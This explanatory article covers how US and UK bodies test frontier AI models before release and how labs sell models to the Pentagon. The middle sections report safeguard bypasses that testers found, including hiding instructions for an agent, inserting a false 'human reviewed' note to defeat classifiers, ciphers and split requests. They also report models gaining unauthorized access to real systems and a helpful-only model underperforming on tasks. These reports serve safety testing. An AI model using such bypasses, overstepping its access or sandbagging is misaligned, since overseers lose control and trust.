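# The overlap of AI safety testing and defense procurement between AI labs and governments

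## What safety testing and defense procurement are, and why their overlap matters

Since 2023, several governments have set up public bodies to test the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a user break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. The same governments buy AI models for their armed forces and intelligence services. In the United States, where most of the leading developers are, the two activities involve the same companies, often the same models, and some of the same agencies. Critics and defenders of this overlap disagree about whether it weakens the testing or improves it.

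A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Companies that develop these models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, are called frontier labs. Labs add safeguards to their models, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests. Pre-deployment testing is the evaluation of a model's abilities and safeguards before its public release. Testers assess what the model could do for someone with bad intentions if it had no safeguards, and then how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards it has. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times feature, describes four experts in a government building in London trying to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax. When it declined, they turned to a custom algorithm. Finding a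 weakness in the safeguards before release gives the lab time to fix it.

Procurement is how a government buys things. Officials decide what they need, choose a supplier, and negotiate a contract that sets the price and the conditions of use. With AI models, the conditions can matter as much as the price, because a lab normally has a usage policy that limits what customers may do with its models, and a military customer may not accept those limits.

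Classification is the legal system for restricting information whose disclosure would damage national security. Only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see classified material, and they handle it on separate computer networks. Classification affects testing because much of what the government knows about weapons and hacking is classified, and it affects procurement because much of the work for which the government wants AI is classified too. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that the department would put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks and into special access programs, which have tighter limits (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

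### Four roles a government can play

A government can deal with a frontier lab as a tester, rule-maker, buyer or user. If a lab builds a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, officials in each role will want something different from it.

Testers want to find and report faults, and they always welcome more time with the model. Rule-makers want a threshold that they can defend in public and apply to every lab, such as a level of hacking ability above which a developer should notify the government. They depend on testers for evidence, but they also answer to politicians who may care more about growth or foreign rivals than about the evidence.

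A defense buyer wants the product soon and on its own terms. The Pentagon office that leads the military's adoption of AI has the job of putting such tools in the hands of "warfighters at speed and scale", according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), a repost of a Pentagon announcement. A buyer in a hurry treats a fault found late as a delay. Buyers also care about testing. In a June 2026 memorandum on AI for national security, President Donald Trump told defense and intelligence agencies to make sure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But a buyer mostly tests whether the product will work for its own purposes, and those tests need not cover what happens when a criminal gets hold of the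 public version.

Finally, the user wants the model to follow instructions. By Mazol's count, as Harper reports, about 80,000 people in the Defense Department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration took office; by September 2026, 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, the department's portal to commercial models, and roughly half a million were using it heavily. Most of that use is office work, but a military network specialist may have a lawful reason to ask for a working attack on a piece of software. If the model refuses, the specialist files a complaint about the same refusal that the tester records as a working safeguard.

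None of these roles is improper in itself, and any government that takes AI seriously will probably end up in all four. Problems arise when one agency or official holds two of them and has to choose between their demands. The tests make this worse, because checking whether a model can attack a network is very nearly the same experiment as checking whether it would be useful for attacking one. The Congressional Research Service mentions both purposes together when it explains that early review gives agencies time to "probe models for offensive and defensive cyber applications".

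### The main agencies

Five agencies do most of the work that matters here.

| Agency | Where it sits | Role toward the labs |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, the US testing center | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Commerce Department | Tester: makes voluntary agreements with labs and leads unclassified evaluations |
| UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office, according to the British government's website | Tester: evaluates models before release and studies ways to reduce their risks |
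| National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects sensitive government networks | Defense Department | Tester, rule-maker and user: helps run classified tests of hacking ability, and its director sets the threshold for extra scrutiny |
| Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026 | Defense Department | Buyer: brings AI tools into military use |
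| National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons | Energy Department | Tester: supplies the nuclear knowledge that civilian evaluators lack |

CAISI has had three names. It began under President Joe Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). In September 2026, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). That fall, the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Below, CAISI refers to the center under all three names.

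The latest change affected only the center's name. The duties listed on NIST's current web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, match those of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The center is to evaluate models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to develop its methods with the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies. This civilian tester also has a promotional role, since it is to be industry's main contact in the government and to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

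That counterpart, UK AISI, grew out of a taskforce that started in April 2023, and it became a model for the American institute, according to the OECD. In February 2025 the British government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and strengthened its focus on security risks, according to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make companies hand over their models and relies on their goodwill.

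The Pentagon's buying office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), grew out of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the department founded in 2018. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks replaced the center with the CDAO in a December 2021 memo, and a 2022 memo directed the new office to "break down barriers to data and AI adoption". In August 2025 her successor moved the office under the department's research and engineering chief. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls that move an effective demotion, though supporters of the move argued that it would speed up delivery. The brief also notes that the department has used "Department of War" as a secondary title since September 2025.

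### Three worries, and the case for overlap

People often lump together objections to the overlap, but it helps to consider them separately because evidence for one may not support another.

Militarization means redirecting a lab's or a tester's work toward military ends. The worry is that safety testing could lead to this, as defense officials learn what a model can do, lab staff get used to working with them, and the relationship moves from testing for hazards to work on weapons. A military contract alone would not prove this, because labs have commercial reasons to sell to the Pentagon whether or not anyone has tested their models. Better evidence would be a contract that grew out of a particular test, or a civilian tester that dropped work on public hazards to measure battlefield usefulness. Evidence that labs outside testing sold to the military as readily as labs that took part would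 weaken the worry, as would evidence that a lab could turn down military work and still be tested as before.

A public body is captured when its judgment favors the interests of those it is meant to judge, or those of a political or military patron. A tester that depends on the labs' goodwill for access has a reason to go easy on all of them, while a tester under pressure from a patron has a reason to go easy on the patron's suppliers and hard on companies that have fallen out with it. The two forms therefore call for different evidence. Signs of capture would include softened or delayed findings about a model the government was buying, or treatment of labs that varied with their standing with the Pentagon. The strongest evidence against capture would be an unwelcome finding about such a model, published by people who then kept their jobs. A lack of published findings is hard to interpret,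 because officials may withhold a result that would help attackers or one that would embarrass someone, and outsiders can't tell which.

Privileged access is government use of a model, or of a less restricted version of it, that others do not have. Any pre-deployment test involves some privileged access, because testers need the model before its release and may need some safeguards switched off to measure its full abilities. The concern is that this access could extend beyond testing. An intelligence agency would confirm that concern if it ran operations with a model it had received for evaluation, or kept the less restricted version after the evaluation ended. Contract terms that confined the model to testing, with usage logs that the lab or an inspector could check, would largely address the concern.

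A counterargument is that only security agencies have the threat knowledge and secure facilities that good testing requires. To judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is dangerous, someone has to know whether the answer is right, and the people who know are not allowed to tell anyone who lacks a clearance. Much the same is true of the hacking methods of foreign intelligence services. On this view, a civilian tester that didn't work closely with security agencies would miss the dangers that matter most. Secrecy may also protect the test itself, because a lab cannot train its model to pass questions it has never seen.

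The argument would gain support from cases where classified testing caught a serious danger that unclassified testing had missed and the lab then fixed it. It would lose support if outside researchers without clearances regularly found the same faults, or if the security agencies had too few people who could do the work. Such a shortage is a real possibility, since *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, reports that the administration has cut the staff of the main civilian cybersecurity agency by a third and purged the NSA's leadership.

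If the argument from expertise is sound, people with classified knowledge must take part in testing, but it does not follow that the agencies that buy and use the models should run the tests or decide who sees the results. The Brennan Center notes that Congress could set up and fund an independent authority for testing, and the argument does not rule out such a body hiring cleared staff.

The evidence is hard to collect because test results may be classified, contracts are often confidential, and the buyers have lately become harder to observe. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that after the Pentagon's AI office was renamed, it removed most of its officials from its public website, and spokespersons would not confirm who runs Maven Smart System, the military's main AI platform for command and intelligence.

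### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

- October 30, 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and establishes its AI Safety Institute.
- January 20, 2025: President Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110.
- February 2025: Britain renames its institute the AI Security Institute.
- June 3, 2025: Lutnick announces the conversion of the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI.
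- June and July 2025: The Pentagon awards contracts to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.
- December 2025: The Pentagon opens GenAI.mil to its personnel.
- February 2026: The Defense Department designates Anthropic a "supply chain risk", by the Brennan Center's dating.
- June 2, 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up voluntary early government access to models with advanced hacking abilities.
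- September 29, 2026: Trump signs the order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".
- October 12, 2026: The White House plans to take in three senior CAISI officials, according to a news report relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).
- November 13, 2026: The Pentagon renames its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office.

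## How governments test AI models before release

In the United States, pre-deployment testing rests on voluntary agreements between each lab and CAISI. The lab delivers a model, often in several versions with different safeguards. CAISI's staff test it, sometimes with specialists from other agencies and on classified networks, and tell the lab what they found. The lab may later publish some of the results in a document it writes, or the public may learn nothing. UK AISI works in much the same way, and several of the examples below are British because more of its results are public.

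### The agreements

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each was a memorandum of understanding, which sets out what the parties intend to do. Such memoranda are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after public release and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

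Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on May 5, 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, these also allow evaluation before release and further study afterwards. NIST's stated purpose shifted from mostly safety in 2024 to national security in 2026, and it wanted the new agreements to give the government a clear view of "the state of international AI competition". They support testing in classified environments, which NIST did not mention in 2024.

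NIST adds that CAISI renegotiated its "previously announced partnerships" to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's July 2025 list of policy steps. The phrase most likely refers to the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI, since those were the ones NIST announced in 2024, though Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* treats the three new deals as the renegotiated ones.

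By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements, including some on advanced models that were still unreleased. The total also includes assessments after release, and NIST did not list the models.

NIST has announced these agreements without publishing their texts, so outsiders don't know how long before release the government receives a model, how long it may keep the model, which agencies may run it, or whether anyone may use it for purposes other than testing. Slides that NIST (2026) prepared for an advisory committee in March describe some of the terms. The agreements give CAISI "privileged access" to models before and after deployment, keep the exchange of results confidential, and waive the lab's terms of service so that testers can attack the model. Without the waiver, a tester who tried to extract a working cyberattack would violate the lab's usage policy.

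The same slides list "3 MOUs with Frontier labs, UK AISI, GSA", which could mean three labs plus two other partners or three memoranda in total. Either way, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies. The White House finalized its own voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished in September.

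### Handing over the model

Labs "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. Anthropic has supplied both CAISI and UK AISI with versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). These included "helpful-only" models, which follow instructions without the usual refusals of harmful requests.

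Testing a model without its safeguards is sound practice because a refusal hides what the model can do. If the model declines to write an attack on a server, the tester learns that the safeguard worked this time, but not whether the model could have written the attack. Safeguards can fail later if someone finds a jailbreak (a prompt or technique that bypasses them) or steals the model and runs it without them. A government that wants to know the worst case has to test the model without safeguards.

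Testing safeguards also requires a copy of the model without them. Government testers working with Anthropic first developed attacks against an unprotected model, then refined them against increasingly strong defenses. When an attack failed, they could tell whether the defenses had stopped it or it had never worked.

Even a helpful-only model, a version meant to comply with every request, can understate its abilities in tests. In June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two forms: Claude Fable 5 for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of vetted organizations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for both reports that the helpful-only version still tended to consider refusing, or underperforming on, a small fraction of dangerous biology tasks. Anthropic judged that this did not change its conclusions.

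Labs give government testers more than the model. Anthropic gave them the design of its safeguards, a list of known weaknesses and live scores from its classifiers, the filters that sort conversations into harmful and harmless. OpenAI gave UK AISI comparable access in 2025, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). It shared unreleased prototypes and the written reasoning of its safety monitors, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. OpenAI points out that real attackers lack this access. A government tester's success is therefore a poor guide to how easily a criminal would get through.

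Running a model without safeguards has its own risks. Anthropic has described four incidents in cybersecurity evaluations built by one outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The models had no cyber safeguards, which Anthropic calls standard for such tests. In three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. UK AISI has reported another incident from its own testing of Mythos 5. These cases suggest that a tester's ability to isolate a model matters as much for safety as its ability to attack one.

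### Tests for cyber, chemical and biological abilities

CAISI runs automated tests of every kind of frontier model, American and foreign, in software engineering, mathematics and general reasoning. Its national-security evaluations cover cyber, chemical and biological abilities.

The fullest public description of a government cyber test is UK AISI's summary of its work on early versions of Mythos 5, which Anthropic included in the system card. The institute uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with planted weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords. The model starts inside the network with an objective, such as stealing certain data, and has to chain together break-ins on different machines to achieve it.

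Mythos 5 completed one range, a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in six of ten attempts. A harder range, "Doing Life", adds basic defenses such as antivirus software on every machine. No model had finished it. Mythos 5 reached step 21 of 23, as far as any model had, and did so more consistently than the others. Mythos 5 failed on a simulated industrial control system that an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, had completed in three of ten attempts.

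UK AISI concluded that Mythos 5 could attack small, weakly defended business networks once it was inside them. The test ranges have no human defenders to respond when the model sets off an alarm, so the results probably overstate what it could do to a well-run company. However, the institute thought the model would have scored higher with a larger computing allowance.

A recent public example of chemical testing is DualChem, a set of 600 questions that the company Scale AI developed with CAISI. The questions cover topics such as molecular design and synthesis, and they are deliberately ambiguous because the same procedure can make a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Models generally got about half the answers right, and the best got about 67%. Even when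 models recognized the possible misuse, they went on to answer most questions. Scale kept the questions from the labs so that models could not have learned them in training. A private company thus obtained, by not publishing its test, the benefit that defenders of classified testing claim for secrecy.

A model's ability to help make a biological weapon is harder to score, because the work takes many laboratory steps and a model that answers one question well may not help with the next. Governments have published little about how they test for it. Anthropic's own tests of Mythos 5 give an idea of what such testing involves. Some were automated, including questions about virology images and a task in which the model tried to design DNA fragments that would evade DNA suppliers' screening. Others were uplift trials, which measure how much a model adds to what people can do without it. In a chemical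 trial, seven chemists with doctorates worked with the model and three had only the internet, and outside experts graded their plans. With groups that small, the trial could detect only a large effect.

### Who sits in the room

Staff from other agencies take part through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group that CAISI chairs. The Biden administration set it up in November 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members were:

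- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office;
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories;
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency;
- the National Institutes of Health.

By May 2026, participants came from more than ten agencies, though NIST did not name the newcomers. Members lend experts and facilities, help design tests, and join red-teaming, deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

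The Pentagon office that brings AI into military use has thus been a member since the beginning, before the Trump administration's change of emphasis. NIST says only that evaluators "from across government" may participate. It has not said who attended which test, so the office's membership does not prove that a procurement official has watched any particular evaluation.

The taskforce's subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, and "conventional military capabilities". An evaluator could study military capabilities to learn what an enemy might do with an American model or what American forces might do with it. NIST's announcement gives reasons that fit both purposes: keeping adversaries from misusing American technology and maintaining American leadership in AI.

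The March 2026 slides list distributing findings to national-security agencies "for use in their mission space" as one of the taskforce's three goals. For the homeland cybersecurity agency, that presumably means warning companies and getting software patched. The NSA protects government networks and also breaks into foreign ones, so it could use a finding about how well a model attacks networks for either purpose. The slides set no limit on such use. This is the clearest public evidence that CAISI's tests are meant to inform agencies that use AI as well as the labs that make it, although the stated goal covers sharing findings, not the models.

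### Why nuclear testing needs the government

A company cannot assess nuclear weapons risks alone, because the facts needed to check a model's answers are classified. Anthropic therefore turned to the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), whose staff red-teamed Claude models in a secure environment for a year.

Anthropic and the NNSA then built a classifier to spot dangerous nuclear conversations. The NNSA drew up a list of warning signs that distinguish work on a weapon from ordinary talk about nuclear power, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. They couldn't test it on real examples because of the NNSA's secrecy and the privacy of Anthropic's users, so Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts, some harmful and some benign, and ran the classifier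 on them. The NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

In this preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, so the 5.2% of harmful prompts it missed were 3.8% of the whole set. About 73% of the prompts were therefore harmful, and few were benign. If the set had 300 prompts, about 80 were benign, and a classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of benign conversations would still have had roughly a 9% chance of flagging none of them.

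In real use the proportions are reversed, because almost nobody asks a chatbot for a bomb design. If one conversation in 100,000 were dangerous, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 100 false alarms for every real case. When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic, it wrongly flagged conversations that were only about current events during a period of news about the Middle East. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, cleared them. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who didn't know it was running. Anthropic's account gives no error rate for real traffic.

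The procedure may be more instructive than the score for the dispute over overlap. It shows that classified expertise can improve a commercial safeguard in a way no outside researcher could have managed, and that this expertise can reach a lab as a sanitized list. The procedure did not require the NNSA to buy Claude or use it for other work.

### Flaws that government testers have found

Outside the nuclear field, the best-documented results come from two accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on the same day in September 2025.

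CAISI tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer and browses the web on a user's behalf. Its testers used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released version in July 2025. They found two new security flaws, partly by using ChatGPT Agent itself. The flaws looked harmless at first because of other protections, but CAISI then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

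UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 through the release of GPT-5 in August. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which unlock most or all forbidden requests at once. They repeatedly probed prototypes that OpenAI then strengthened, with meetings roughly every week. The institute filed more than a dozen detailed reports, some of which led to changes in the product and others to retrained classifiers. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and triggered so many warnings that an ordinary user would probably have lost their account.

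Testers from both governments attacked the classifiers that Anthropic used to guard Claude. They got past the classifiers completely by inserting a false note that a human had already reviewed the conversation. Other attacks used ciphers or split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces. One universal jailbreak hid harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic redesigned its safeguard architecture instead of patching the single vulnerability.

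These accounts come from the companies themselves, which have an interest in appearing well tested. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* endorse the accounts but add no figures. Neither company mentions a flaw that it decided to leave unfixed. Still, they describe the attacks and repairs in enough detail to suggest that the testing was more than a formality. The testers mostly used the skills of good security researchers and machine-learning engineers. OpenAI credits their national-security expertise, but neither company describes a flaw that only someone with a clearance could have found.

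### What the 2026 system cards add

CAISI stopped publishing its model assessments in June 2026, so the public now gets much of its information about government testing from system cards, in which labs describe the abilities and risks of new models. Most of the government testers mentioned in these cards are British.

UK AISI's testers needed a few hours to develop a jailbreak that got past Fable 5's cyber safeguards and made the model answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete one. Anthropic released Fable 5 while this work was still going on. UK AISI called its results interim and warned against using the time taken to measure the strength of the safeguards.

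A public contest offering rewards for jailbreaks drew about 100,000 attempts, representing perhaps 1,000 hours of effort, against similar safeguards on an older model. It produced no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on particular tasks, but contestants had poorer access than UK AISI and had to complete whole tasks. An unnamed partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on Fable 5, and none worked. Trajectory Labs, a private firm, also got some answers to single questions and, after spending five days adapting an earlier method, used a protected model to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. Time, access and skill seem to matter a great deal in this work, and it seems a private firm can supply at least some of the skill.

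UK AISI's experts also found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable credit UK AISI with discovering several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI's agreements keep results confidential, and it may have reported flaws that the labs fixed without saying so. Readers therefore cannot tell from the cards whether CAISI's tests found anything.

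### CAISI's staff and budget

Published figures for CAISI's budget differ because some include a loan. ABC News reports the $10 million a year that the center receives from Congress. Transformer puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million because CAISI also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. Comparisons with Britain differ for the same reason. ABC News puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of UK AISI's, while Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times as much as CAISI. Both comparisons imply a UK AISI budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

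CAISI's headcount is harder to establish. Transformer reports only that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff. The American team is highly skilled by most accounts, and its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. But the center has lost staff, and by November 2026 it had no permanent director and the head of NIST was filling in. A bill in the House would raise its funding to $20 million, and a separate draft would authorize $100 million.

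CAISI stretches its resources through research agreements with outside groups such as the evaluation organization METR, the think tank RAND, Carnegie Mellon University and Scale AI. For classified subjects, it has to rely on experts from the agencies on the TRAINS Taskforce, because a center with $15 million can't hire its own nuclear physicists and intelligence analysts. The small budget therefore makes CAISI, a civilian tester, more dependent on the departments that also use the models.

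### The unprotected model as a working tool

Testers may learn most from the same version of a model that a military user would want. In one test reported by Anthropic, models had to turn known Firefox crashes into working exploits, with some of the browser's defenses removed. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 trials (88.4%). Its public counterpart, Fable 5, blocks cyber requests or passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which succeeded in 8.8% of trials. A military hacker who needs an exploit will prefer Mythos 5 without safeguards, and so will a defender who wants to find out which flaws to fix before someone else uses them.

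In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level of cyber ability that the company classes as critical. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without a human directing the individual steps, if it has suitable tools and access. OpenAI strengthened the model's protections in response, so evaluators who want to measure its full ability have good reason to ask for a copy without them.

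Evaluation therefore differs from operational use in the terms on which the government holds the model. The waiver in CAISI's memoranda covers jailbreaking and searching for security problems, both of which are testing purposes. There is no published information on whether the agreements forbid other uses or require deletion when a test ends. The lab's oversight may depend on where the model runs. If testers reach it through the lab's own servers, the lab can keep logs and cut off access. On a classified government network, the lab may be unable to see what anyone asks. In any case, negotiating a contract is a more direct way for an agency to seek a less restricted model for its operations.

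## How AI labs sell models to defense and intelligence agencies

The Pentagon gets AI models either directly from the labs or through companies that build the models into their own products. Anthropic, for example, said in July 2025 that it had just won a Pentagon contract and that its model Claude was already running on classified networks through Palantir, a data-analysis company with a large defense business. In November 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that much of the military's work with generative AI still appeared to consist of small projects and tests.

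### The 2025 contracts

OpenAI won the first of four main contracts in June 2025, and the Pentagon announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI on July 14. The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, awarded all four contracts, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The CDAO (2025) wanted the companies to develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas". An AI agent takes actions as well as writing text. If asked about a shortage of spare parts, for example, an agent might check the inventory, fill in an order and send it to an officer for approval.

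OpenAI and the department described the work differently. OpenAI (2025) mentioned health care for service members and their families, data on purchasing programs, and cyber defense. The department's notice of the same award, reproduced by the contract database HigherGov, refers to prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains".

The contracts fit the department's broader description. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers that the outlet obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes to improve "military advantage" or military decision-making, in areas from logistics to intelligence and warfighting. Later amendments added products, but the government blacked out the product descriptions.

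The Pentagon also bought expertise. All four companies agreed to brief it on their models' performance and where the technology is heading, forecast the risks of future models, comment on its AI strategy, and join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. In return, the Pentagon may give them test data for military tasks, briefings on operations and threats, and its plans for adopting AI.

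Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. The CDAO gets its risk forecasts from the seller, under a contract the seller presumably hopes to extend. It also has another source of information about risks through its membership in the TRAINS Taskforce, which helps CAISI test models.

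The $200 million figure is a ceiling, the most the CDAO can pay each company under its agreement. At signing, the CDAO obligated (legally set aside) $1,999,998 for each company, about 1% of the ceiling. The obligations total just under $8 million, against a combined ceiling of $800 million. The office can spend more by exercising options but doesn't have to, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*.

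The notices for OpenAI, Anthropic (in HigherGov) and Google (in EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025)) all give the same sum. The fourth notice names AIQ Phase LLC as the supplier, not xAI. According to EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025), this notice has the same date and terms as the others and the next number in the series, so xAI very probably signed through AIQ Phase.

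At the end of March 2026, HigherGov still showed only $2 million obligated to OpenAI, although the department had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and amended it to put OpenAI's models on classified networks. Either that work had cost almost nothing under this agreement, or the public data did not include the payments.

### An agreement outside the usual rules

Each of the four contracts is an "other transaction agreement" for a prototype. Ordinary federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a rulebook with standard terms and conditions. Other transaction agreements fall outside it, so the two sides can negotiate terms from scratch, according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a study by GAO, Congress's audit office. Companies that rarely sell to the government often prefer this because they may not want to build a special accounting system for one customer,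 wait a long time for a contract, or give up intellectual property.

The department may use such an agreement for a prototype if it meets at least one of four legal conditions. One condition is that a "nontraditional" defense contractor takes part, which need not be a small or new company. GAO counts Microsoft as nontraditional, and Microsoft received $1.7 billion through these agreements in four years.

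*The rise of the military-technology complex* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) explains that the Competition in Contracting Act, which requires open competition for most federal purchases, does not apply to these agreements. The department can still hold a contest, and HigherGov lists the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements as competed, though it does not give the number of bidders. The label matters because once a company that won its agreement in competition has completed a successful prototype, the department may award it production work without another contest. A lab could therefore go from $2 million of prototyping to a far larger sale without facing a rival bid, and it is unclear how far losing companies could challenge the award in court.

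Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon purchasing under President Barack Obama and encouraged these agreements in some cases, told the Bulletin that they are also a perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals. He said a badly written one makes it very hard to hold the contractor to account. Some military officials seem to share the concern. GAO examined 18 weapon systems that began with prototype agreements and found that officials planned to switch ten of them to standard contracts for production, to see the contractors' costs more clearly and reduce the risk of overpaying.

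Even so, the department relies on these agreements more and more. It obligated $1.8 billion through them in fiscal year 2016 and more than $18 billion in fiscal year 2024. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made them the default for the department's software programs.

The public learns little about these agreements. The department sends Congress a list of them every year but does not publish it, and the notices of the four AI awards are only a few sentences long. The Intercept obtained the contracts only by suing, and the government redacted many of the pages it released. Each lab negotiates its own terms, so one lab may secure a limit on military use that another lacks, and outsiders have no standard clause to consult.

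### How usage policies opened to the military

Before a lab can sell to the military, its own rules have to allow it. Until 2024, OpenAI's terms banned use for "military and warfare". By September 2026, its limits on the Pentagon were much narrower and left most military work open. Company spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that OpenAI's signed agreement with the Pentagon rules out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, or high-stakes automated decisions.

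According to The Intercept, Google's old rule restricted surveillance and technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help injure them. Read literally, a scheduling tool for an army base would have complied with Google's rule but violated OpenAI's. Google dropped the restriction in 2025, the year of its Pentagon contract.

Google employees have had less success resisting this work recently than they did in 2018. That year, thousands of them protested against Project Maven, the Pentagon's first large effort to use AI on surveillance images, and Google did not renew the contract. In spring 2026, hundreds of employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified work, arguing that harmful uses could occur without their knowledge, the Miami Herald reported. Google signed an agreement for classified networks the same week.

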